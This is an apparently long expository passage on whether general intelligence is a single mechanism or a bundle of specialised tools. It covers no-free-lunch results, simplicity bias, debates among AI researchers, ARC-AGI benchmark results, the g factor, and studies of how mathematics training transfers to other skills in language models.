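Suppose a village bus either runs (1) or does not run (0) on each of Friday, Saturday and Sunday, so there are 2³ = 8 possible timetables. Visitors see what happens on Friday and Saturday and then predict Sunday. One always predicts that Sunday will be the same as Saturday, and another always predicts the opposite.

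| Friday | Saturday | Sunday | "Same as Saturday" | "Opposite of Saturday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each visitor is right for four timetables out of eight, and no other method can do better. Whatever happened on Friday and Saturday, two timetables fit, one with a bus on Sunday and one without. Any prediction for Sunday is right for only one of them. There are four possible combinations for Friday and Saturday, so every method is right four times.

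Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general form in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are *n* inputs and *k* possible labels, and a learner has seen the labels of *m* inputs. Then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit those labels. For any other input, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these rules, a fraction of 1/*k*, give each label.

The result is harder to accept when the examples have an obvious pattern. In another case from the same paper, a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But 19¹⁶ rules fit the three examples, and as many of them turn 0 into 9 as into 0. One is

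*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11),

where numbers start again from 0 after 18, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The product is zero when *x* is 4, 8 or 11, so the rule fits all three examples. When *x* is 0 the formula gives −352, and adding 19 nineteen times brings this to 9.

People prefer the first rule because it is simpler. A preference for some rules over others before seeing any evidence is an inductive bias, and nobody can learn from examples without one. Experience cannot be the original source of the bias, because using past problems to predict future ones already requires a bias. Natural selection has the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population in which each creature is born with a fixed rule and dies if the rule gives a wrong answer. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better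 than chance on the fourth.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) therefore argues that nobody can call a learner general without assuming some range of tasks, stated or not. As Goldfeder and colleagues argue, the theorem rules out a learner that is good at every conceivable task. But it gives no advantage to specialists either. Averaged over all eight timetables, an expert on buses is also right half the time. The expert does better in real life because real timetables have patterns that suit the expert's bias. The theorem cannot establish how many other fields have patterns that suit the same bias, because that depends on facts about the world.

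### Why one learner can work in many fields

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a great many fields can share one bias, toward simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost never have a program much shorter than the list itself. Fewer than one in a million strings of 0s and 1s of a given length have a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string.

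The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible set of data, and nearly all of these have no pattern to learn. Real data are much more compressible. A learner that can represent complicated rules but prefers simple ones could therefore do well in many fields, as long as those fields have simple patterns.

Goldblum and colleagues tested this with neural networks designed for photographs. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel for each column, and trained the networks to predict the right category. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, which should have been a serious handicap for networks designed to detect edges and shapes, but the networks still did well on new examples. The researchers also gave GPT-3, an early LLM, sequences of numbers generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* produces 0, 3,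 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complicated. This bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in much smaller versions.

Some of the bias towards simplicity comes from the design of the network. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings were also more likely to produce simple, repetitive sequences than complicated ones.

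Even when different problems need different methods, a computer can choose the method. Suppose it tries 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate a probability above 99% that this model's error rate on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. A bundle could choose among its tools this way whenever it had enough examples with known answers. The village council did not have enough for its bus problem.

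LeCun could accept all this evidence and still say that the networks are specialised in simple patterns. He makes a similar point in the interview, where he says that by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. That is true, but a system that specialised in every field with a simple pattern could cover chess, airline delays and much of physics, a much wider range than specialists usually have.

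Simplicity also depends on the language of description. Anyone who knows *Hamlet* can identify the whole play with the words "text of Hamlet", while someone who has never heard of it would need every line. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore propose a bias towards programs that are short for someone with the information already available. Their ideal learner considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer could do this exactly, but they see evidence that the most advanced AI systems approximate it. They prove that another method can predict better than the ideal learner only to the extent that it already contains information about the data, as a chess program with a built-in library of openings does. Specialists therefore have a real but limited advantage, which shrinks as the general learner gains access to the same information.

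### The dispute with Hassabis and Musk

LeCun's view led to a public argument in December 2025. On a podcast, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and described human generality as an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepts the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every computable environment. A general intelligence only needs a design that lets it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis believes human brains and foundation models both meet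 this condition, because both are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program.

Magnus Carlsen cannot play chess perfectly, because he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis is impressed that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or attention to learn more than a tiny fraction of what is computable. A simple calculation supports this claim. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has to cover 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Most such rules have no pattern, so learning one means memorising more than a million separate answers. A phone could store them in only 131 kilobytes, but no person could remember them all. With enough paper,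 though, a person could write them down and look them up.

The comparison with Turing machines is also weaker than it sounds, because even a row of simple cells following Rule 110 can carry out any computation, as noted in the reply to Ruthenis. Hassabis needs the stronger claim that brains can find the right program in a reasonable time. The best evidence for that claim is the range of things people have learned to do, and Turing's theory adds little to it.

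Much of the dispute is about words. Neither side believes that any mind can do everything, and both agree that people can learn a great deal. LeCun told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". Another part of the dispute is factual, and the two sides could test it by comparing a broad system with a specialist on the same task and with the same budget. If the broad system matched specialists in many fields, there would be much less reason to follow the advice to specialise.

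They also disagree about how close AI is to human intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that by mid-2026 Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun suggested that current LLMs are not intelligent. LeCun quoted a saying based on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". AI's solutions to long-open mathematical problems are strong evidence of intelligence by that standard, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. LeCun could object that the models had trained on a lot of other mathematics.

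Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the development of Google's Gemini models, took a position between the two. He said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The mathematical results have since removed the second objection.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel keep the word "general" but deny that general intelligence is a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. But nobody has a correct way to decide how much each goal should count.

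| | Mathematics | Housework | Average | Average if housework counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| System B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

System A is more intelligent by one average and System B by the other, and neither average is more correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that no single scale runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. There is also no sharp break between narrow and general, which contradicts Ruthenis's claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it.

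Some comparisons are still possible. If one system can do everything another can, at least as well, and can also do other things, it is more capable however anyone weights the goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine abilities and weaknesses in ways that people do not. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, yet an image classifier will mislabel it. In a 2019 study, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. This counts against the view of some critics that such errors prove the classifier never understood anything. People also make strange mistakes, such as falling for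 optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore warn against judging an AI system's general intelligence by one absurd failure or one excellent IQ test score.

Proponents of this view also argue that people can achieve their goals in only a few environments, and would quickly fail in the deep sea or the sky. But people have built submarines and aircraft that let them operate in both places, whereas no chess program has built anything to help it cope outside chess.

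### A module for acquiring skills

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, from about 2014, Stuart Armstrong calls the no-free-lunch theorems "uninteresting" as they stand, since nobody needs a mind that does well in every possible environment. He asks whether a stronger claim might be true, namely that being very good in many fields at once is extremely hard.

He illustrates the idea with three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its three scores, so a very low score in one area seriously weakens it. Suppose systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system is the best to build.

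Combining two specialists would normally change this. A system with the best scores of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes instead that the two interfere so badly that the result is (21, 21, 5), with a power of only 2,205. The conclusion depends on this invented figure. LLMs, which combine many skills in one model, suggest that interference is often much milder. They are weaker evidence about combining skills as different as conversation and physical movement.

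Armstrong still thought that general intelligence was possible. A commenter objected that humans already specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot, especially when each generation builds on what earlier ones learned.

Another commenter suggested that the closest thing to a general part of the mind might be a "skill acquisition module", which could produce specialised modules for new fields without being generally intelligent itself. People learn many skills this way, though perhaps only those they can relate to something the brain already handles well, such as space or social life. A mind with a few more such basic ways of thinking might seem superintelligent to us.

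This suggestion brings several of the views closer together. Skills could be as narrow as Kilov believes even if the ability to acquire them is broad. The module would do much the same job as the learner in an SAI and as Drexler's services that build other services. Soares's question also applies to it, because a module that can produce a specialist for any field may already need a broad understanding of the world.

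The module would make new tools, but it might have no good way to choose which ones to make. One commenter imagined a system that is very good at creating specialists and terrible at choosing their goals. Goldfeder and colleagues leave a similar question open when they decline to define which tasks are useful. LeCun expects people to make these choices. In the interview with Manyika, he says that even if AI systems become better researchers than humans, "we will still be their boss" and tell them what to work on.

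## Can tests tell a general mind from a large bundle?

A test shows what a system does, and a large enough bundle could in principle do whatever a general mind does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table.

### Block's table

Some people used the Turing test to define intelligence, counting anything that could pass for a person in conversation as intelligent. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objected that human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and giving a stock reply, and his secretary asked to talk to it alone. Block therefore improved the definition by removing the judge, so that a system would count as intelligent if it could respond sensibly to any remark.

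Block then described a machine that satisfies this definition for an hour at a time. As McDermott (2013) explains in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, programmers would first list every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the questioner's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

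The table is a bundle of the narrowest possible tools, because each entry works in exactly one situation. The search through the list acts as the router.

Nobody could build the table, because it would need a reply to every possible input. If the questioner has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and types 100 of them, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and there are already that many possible inputs of 20 words. Leaving out nonsense doesn't help much. If only ten words could sensibly follow each word, 100 words would still give 10¹⁰⁰ inputs.

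McDermott reports a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek to add a limit on program size to the Turing test. A program that handles 10⁴⁰⁰ inputs and fits on an ordinary computer must reuse the same pieces. Behaviour alone can't exclude a bundle in principle. Adding the size limit excludes a bundle with a separate tool for each input, but not every bundle, since a thousand well-chosen tools that combine easily would also fit on an ordinary computer.

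McDermott doubts that the table is obviously unintelligent. Suppose a program modelled a human mind, and automatic rules rewrote it step by step to run faster by storing more and more results in advance. The last step would produce the table. If the first program could think, at which step did the thinking stop? McDermott suggests that the table might have the same intelligence as the original program, with a shorter lifespan.

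That is a fair reply to Block's intuition about toasters, but the shorter lifespan matters here because the table has no replies for the sixty-first minute and cannot learn any. McDermott also points out that judges must not compare notes, because they might discover that one table governed all their conversations. A long enough test would reveal both weaknesses in the machine's behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* goes further and argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

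### Three ways to measure generality

In 2007 Legg and Hutter put their definition of intelligence into a formula, which adds up a system's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the system and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or a market. *V* is the total reward the system can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

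This formula gives higher scores for breadth, especially across simple environments, regardless of how a system acquired its skill. A bundle with a good tool for each of the simpler environments could get most of the available score. Its router would have to identify its environment from experience, which is a kind of learning, but the formula does not penalise a table that an engineer filled in beforehand. The measure is also theoretical, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

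François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a measure in 2019 that does include such a penalty. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In a much simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task earns

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

The numerator is larger when the test differs more from what the system has practised. The denominator counts only knowledge and practice relevant to the task. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 190. Their totals are 20 and 200, so the first program scores ten times as high.

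Block's table would get almost no credit, because the programmers supplied all its replies as prior knowledge. The festival's pairing program would do no better, although the person who wrote it might do well. But scoring this way requires measuring prior knowledge, and nobody has a good way to do that for a language model trained on much of the internet.

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated generality from capability. A test could have ten kinds of task, each at ten levels of difficulty, for a total of 100 tasks.

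| Tasks solved at level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| System B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Both systems score 50, so they are equally capable by this count. But System A can do every kind of task up to level 5, while System B might do five kinds up to level 10 and fail at the other five completely. A system is more general when its limits vary less across kinds of task. Both systems' limits would average 5, with a standard deviation of 0 for System A and 5 for System B.

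The profile shows how evenly ability is spread, but not whether one mechanism or ten produced it. System A looks like the general mind and System B like the bundle, but ten separate programs, each competent up to level five in its own field, would produce the same row as System A.

### Whether general intelligence is compact

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on GreaterWrong, describes two ways general intelligence might work. If general intelligence is compact, some methods work well on most real problems without being combinations of narrower methods. Under the ensemble hypothesis, such methods don't exist or are hopelessly inefficient, and every general intelligence consists of many narrow problem solvers plus some way to choose, combine or create them.

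The distinction between a general mind and a large bundle depends on efficiency. Checking names one by one will find any name in any list, but in a list of a million names it takes about 500,000 checks on average. If the list is in alphabetical order, repeatedly opening it at the middle and discarding the wrong half takes at most 20 checks, but this method doesn't work on a jumbled list. In effect, the ensemble hypothesis is that most of the world's problems are like this, so that each can be solved quickly by a specialised method, but any method that works on all of them is slow.

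The two hypotheses make different predictions about transfer. If general intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting events in one field should get better in many others, including new ones. If it is an ensemble, the system has to learn each field separately. The essay concludes that AI would improve much more slowly in that case, because each improvement would help in only one field.

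The essay cites face recognition as evidence. Damage to one region of the brain can leave adults unable to tell faces apart although they still recognise objects, and a very rare condition leaves people able to recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay argues that a general mechanism for faces would not narrow in this way.

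Like Kilov's studies of experts, the babies' narrowing may be better evidence about finished skills than about learning. Babies start with a broad ability, and experience tunes it to the faces they see. The essay mentions that in people born blind, the brain's visual areas can take on other work such as reading braille, which suggests that the underlying machinery is flexible. The essay also accepts that an ensemble could create new narrow solvers when it needs them, which again raises Soares's question of whether whatever builds them is itself general.

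### ARC-AGI and the problem of practice

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. Chollet designed them this way so that prior knowledge would help very little.

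Bundles made some progress anyway. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that people had written. Ordinary language models did poorly, but the first reasoning models did much better. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

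Training on similar puzzles then undermined both versions of the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, few puzzles in the test will be very different from those the model has seen. The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the puzzles represented colours as numbers. The prompt did not explain the code, yet the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

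A model with so much practice is somewhat like Block's table, because its developers have covered the possible questions so densely that it rarely has to adapt. The table needed an entry for every input, but a network needs far fewer examples because it can fill the gaps between nearby ones. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The model is tiny by the standards of language models, so a respectable score evidently doesn't require broad ability.

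#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to do it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

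The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs 1,000 lines by itself and a single 1,000-line program can solve both, the games are too similar. Keeping the games different makes the test harder for a bundle, since a tool for one game will help little with the next.

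The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. People can solve all the games. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a system for playing them, gives the best AI score at launch as 0.51% and the highest verified score for any model released by June as 1.52%.

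By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on games the foundation does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a similar run the model took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The foundation found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

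The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
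| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal, who reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Only the network's memory of its own work changed between the two conditions. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, so the higher scores are probably the fairer comparison with people.

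#### What the games measure

A fixed bundle could not do this unless someone had prepared tools for games its builders had never seen. GPT-6 Astra evidently can learn new tasks, at least within this format. When the foundation let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and moving patrols.

The count of actions still leaves out much of what Chollet's formula puts in the denominator. It excludes thinking, so a model can consider thousands of plans before each move without lowering its score. It also excludes training, and a model may have learned from far more games than any person has played. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, while the foundation's human players cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Most of the human fee was for people's time, so the two figures aren't directly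 comparable, but they show how much effort a count of moves can leave out.

The systems with the best scores are also hard to classify as either compact minds or ensembles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built from an open-source language model that fits on limited hardware. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tests guesses with short bursts of moves, then saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices instead of any single component. But the same language model makes the guesses and writes the scripts throughout, so the other parts are mostly tools for a single learner.

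The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a clear way to win, unlike most of life. The "goal-setting" they require is also limited, because a player has to discover an aim that the designer has already chosen. They don't require a player to notice unprompted that something needs doing, such as checking the bus timetable weeks before a chess festival.

### Profiles and correlations

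Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured breadth directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten areas of ability from a standard theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning and memory, and gave each 10% of the total. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Adding the scores for the ten areas treats each area as a separate tool, worth the same whatever else the system can do. Multiplying them would have given GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero in at least one area. A fair total would probably fall between the two, since a system that can't remember last week can still solve an equation but can't learn a job. The ten separate scores are more informative than either total.

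#### The g factor

Psychologists often compare many people's scores instead of looking at one system's profile. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and explained this by a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on every test.

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. In Spearman's figures, French and English had a correlation of 0.67. The share of variation that one score predicts in the other is the square of the correlation, so English scores predict about 45% of the variation in French scores (0.67²), not the 67% given in GreaterWrong. French had a correlation of 0.88 with a central score based on all the tests, so that score accounts for about 77% of the variation in French scores.

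If *g* were all that French and English had in common, the correlation between them would equal French's correlation with *g* multiplied by English's. French's correlation with *g* is 0.88 and the correlation between French and English is 0.67, so English's correlation with *g* would need to be about 0.76.

Another mechanism can produce the same number. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate in Spearman's pattern without any general factor. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent parts, each test uses 67 of them at random, and a score is the sum of how well those parts work. Two tests will share about 45 parts (67% of 67), so the correlation between them will be about 45/67, or 0.67. Pupils with good scores in French would tend to have good scores in English because the tests overlap, even though no part of the mind serves every test.

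Correlations can also miss a mechanism that everyone shares equally. GreaterWrong compares *g* with a "Fly-Q" for pigeons. Measuring which pigeons fly faster or turn more tightly might reveal a common factor, but it wouldn't explain how any pigeon stays in the air, which is what someone building an aircraft would need to know. Similarly, if every person had exactly the same general reasoner, it would explain much of what people can do without explaining any of the differences between them.

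AI models show a similar pattern. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, but suggested that it might reflect achievement instead of intelligence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found in 2025 that one dimension explained much of the variation between models' benchmark scores. A second dimension distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fit this description so well.

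Differences in training spending may explain much of the general factor in AI. A company that spends more on training usually gets a model that is better at everything, just as a more expensive penknife may have both a better blade and better scissors. Scores on different tests would therefore rise together across models even if each model were a bundle of specialised tools.

The pattern also may not hold on a new kind of test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists two models with the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and similar scores on ARC-AGI-2.

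| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

From the first two columns alone, anyone would have expected the models to be about equally good at the games. Some of the gap may come from the harness, but a correlation across familiar tests is a poor guide to how a model will perform on an unfamiliar one.

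### Withholding a science

A commenter under Ruthenis's 2023 post suggested a test that practice could not invalidate. Developers would remove everything about one science from a model's training data, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. They would train the model on the rest, show it the problems that led people to create the field, and see whether it invented the field itself.

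Ruthenis agreed that such tests would be useful. But on Ruthenis's own theory, an AI that failed them could still be generally intelligent, because a newly general AI can behave for some time like a very good narrow system. Passing would be much stronger evidence, since Ruthenis believed that existing models could only combine modules they had acquired in training.

The test is hard to run properly. Ideas from complexity theory appear throughout cryptography and programming, so a filter that caught every trace would remove much of computer science, and one that missed a few might leave the answer in place. The choice of problems also gives the model a hint, because people who already know the field pick questions that lead to it. The field's founders had to see for themselves that those questions belonged together. Passing would therefore show that a model can make a new tool on request,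 but not that it can decide which tool is worth making.

Filtering training data by date is cleaner than filtering it by subject. Demis Hassabis has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in the early twentieth century and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In late 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced language models trained only on old texts, in one case none later than 1913. They built the models for studying history. The models have only four billion parameters, so if one failed to discover general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was not very capable at anything. Failure would not rule out a general mind, since nearly every physicist alive in 1913 also failed to discover the theory.

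Unsolved problems are a natural version of the test, and AI has passed it in mathematics, for example by proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But mathematicians had already stated these problems exactly and spent generations deciding that they mattered. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize's organisers think AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has formalised them. They are planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require a new idea instead of a new use for an old one.

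## Do skills share machinery inside today's AI models?

Although an LLM is a single file of numbers, training might have filled it with thousands of separate tools, as Ruthenis supposed in 2023, or with fewer mechanisms that each serve many tasks. Researchers can't easily distinguish these possibilities by testing the model from outside, but they can also train it on one task and measure its performance on others, observe which parts become active, or keep a subject out of its training data. In a pure bundle of tools, changing one would not affect the others.

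### What practice in mathematics does to other skills

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Developers often use it on mathematics because a program can check the answers. If a model uses some of the same machinery for mathematics and other tasks, training it only on mathematics should improve its performance on those tasks too.

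Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that for most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gain did not carry over to other fields. They then trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning (RL) and the other by imitating a larger model's solutions. The RL copy rose from 13.0% to 55.7% on a mathematics competition for schools and from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test. The copy trained by imitation did almost as well in the competition, but its programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

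Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tests that need little reasoning, this ratio was 29% for the RL copy. Most of that comes from one test of answering questions in conversation, where the score nearly tripled from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test, the ratio is about 5%. Because the model was already capable, its 10% starting score may also reflect good answers given in the wrong form.

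In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems from the same collection. The two models often changed in opposite directions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| Programming | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
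| Planning | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Using software tools | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Science questions | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 32.5% |

The same model, Qwen, became very slightly better at following instructions in the first study and almost seven points worse in the second. Transfer from mathematics is therefore real but unreliable, and it depends on details of the training as well as on what the tasks have in common.

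#### Choosing methods or learning them

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) mainly changes which methods a model chooses. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after RL, and grouped the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the model used three methods before RL and the same method all 16 times afterwards.

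In their mathematical model, RL keeps the methods that training favours, in their original proportions, and drops the others. The chance of choosing a suitable method for a new task then becomes

*P*(favoured and suitable) ÷ *P*(favoured),

where both probabilities come from the model before training. Suppose it uses method A half the time, method B 30% of the time and method C 20% of the time, and mathematics favours A and B. If a new task needs B, the chance of choosing it rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If the task needs C, the chance falls from 0.2 to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and ruin another, without changing how well the model carries out any method.

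The tools would then be separate but the router shared. The evidence only partly fits this, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question had used. Results from repeated attempts are also mixed. Given 1,024 tries at each competition problem, Qwen solved 27 of 30 before training and 25 afterwards, although its success rate on a single try had doubled. On a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, the share it could solve in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51% after training.

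#### Which practice transfers best

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six fields and found that training on mathematics was among the least useful for the others. Training small models on tables of data improved their results on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 points for the same amount of training on mathematics. Training on a mixture of all six gave better results in every field than training on any single one.

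They also measured sharing inside the network. A training step moves the parameters θ a small distance η against the gradient *g*, the direction in which the error grows fastest. A step on mathematics changes the error *L* on tables approximately as follows:

*L*(tables, after) ≈ *L*(tables, before) − η (*g*(maths) · *g*(tables)).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and both skills improve. If they are at right angles, practice in mathematics does nothing for tables, as in a bundle of separate tools. If they point in opposite directions, improving one skill makes the other worse. Yang and colleagues found only small similarities between fields, but random variation between training examples also makes gradients look less alike.

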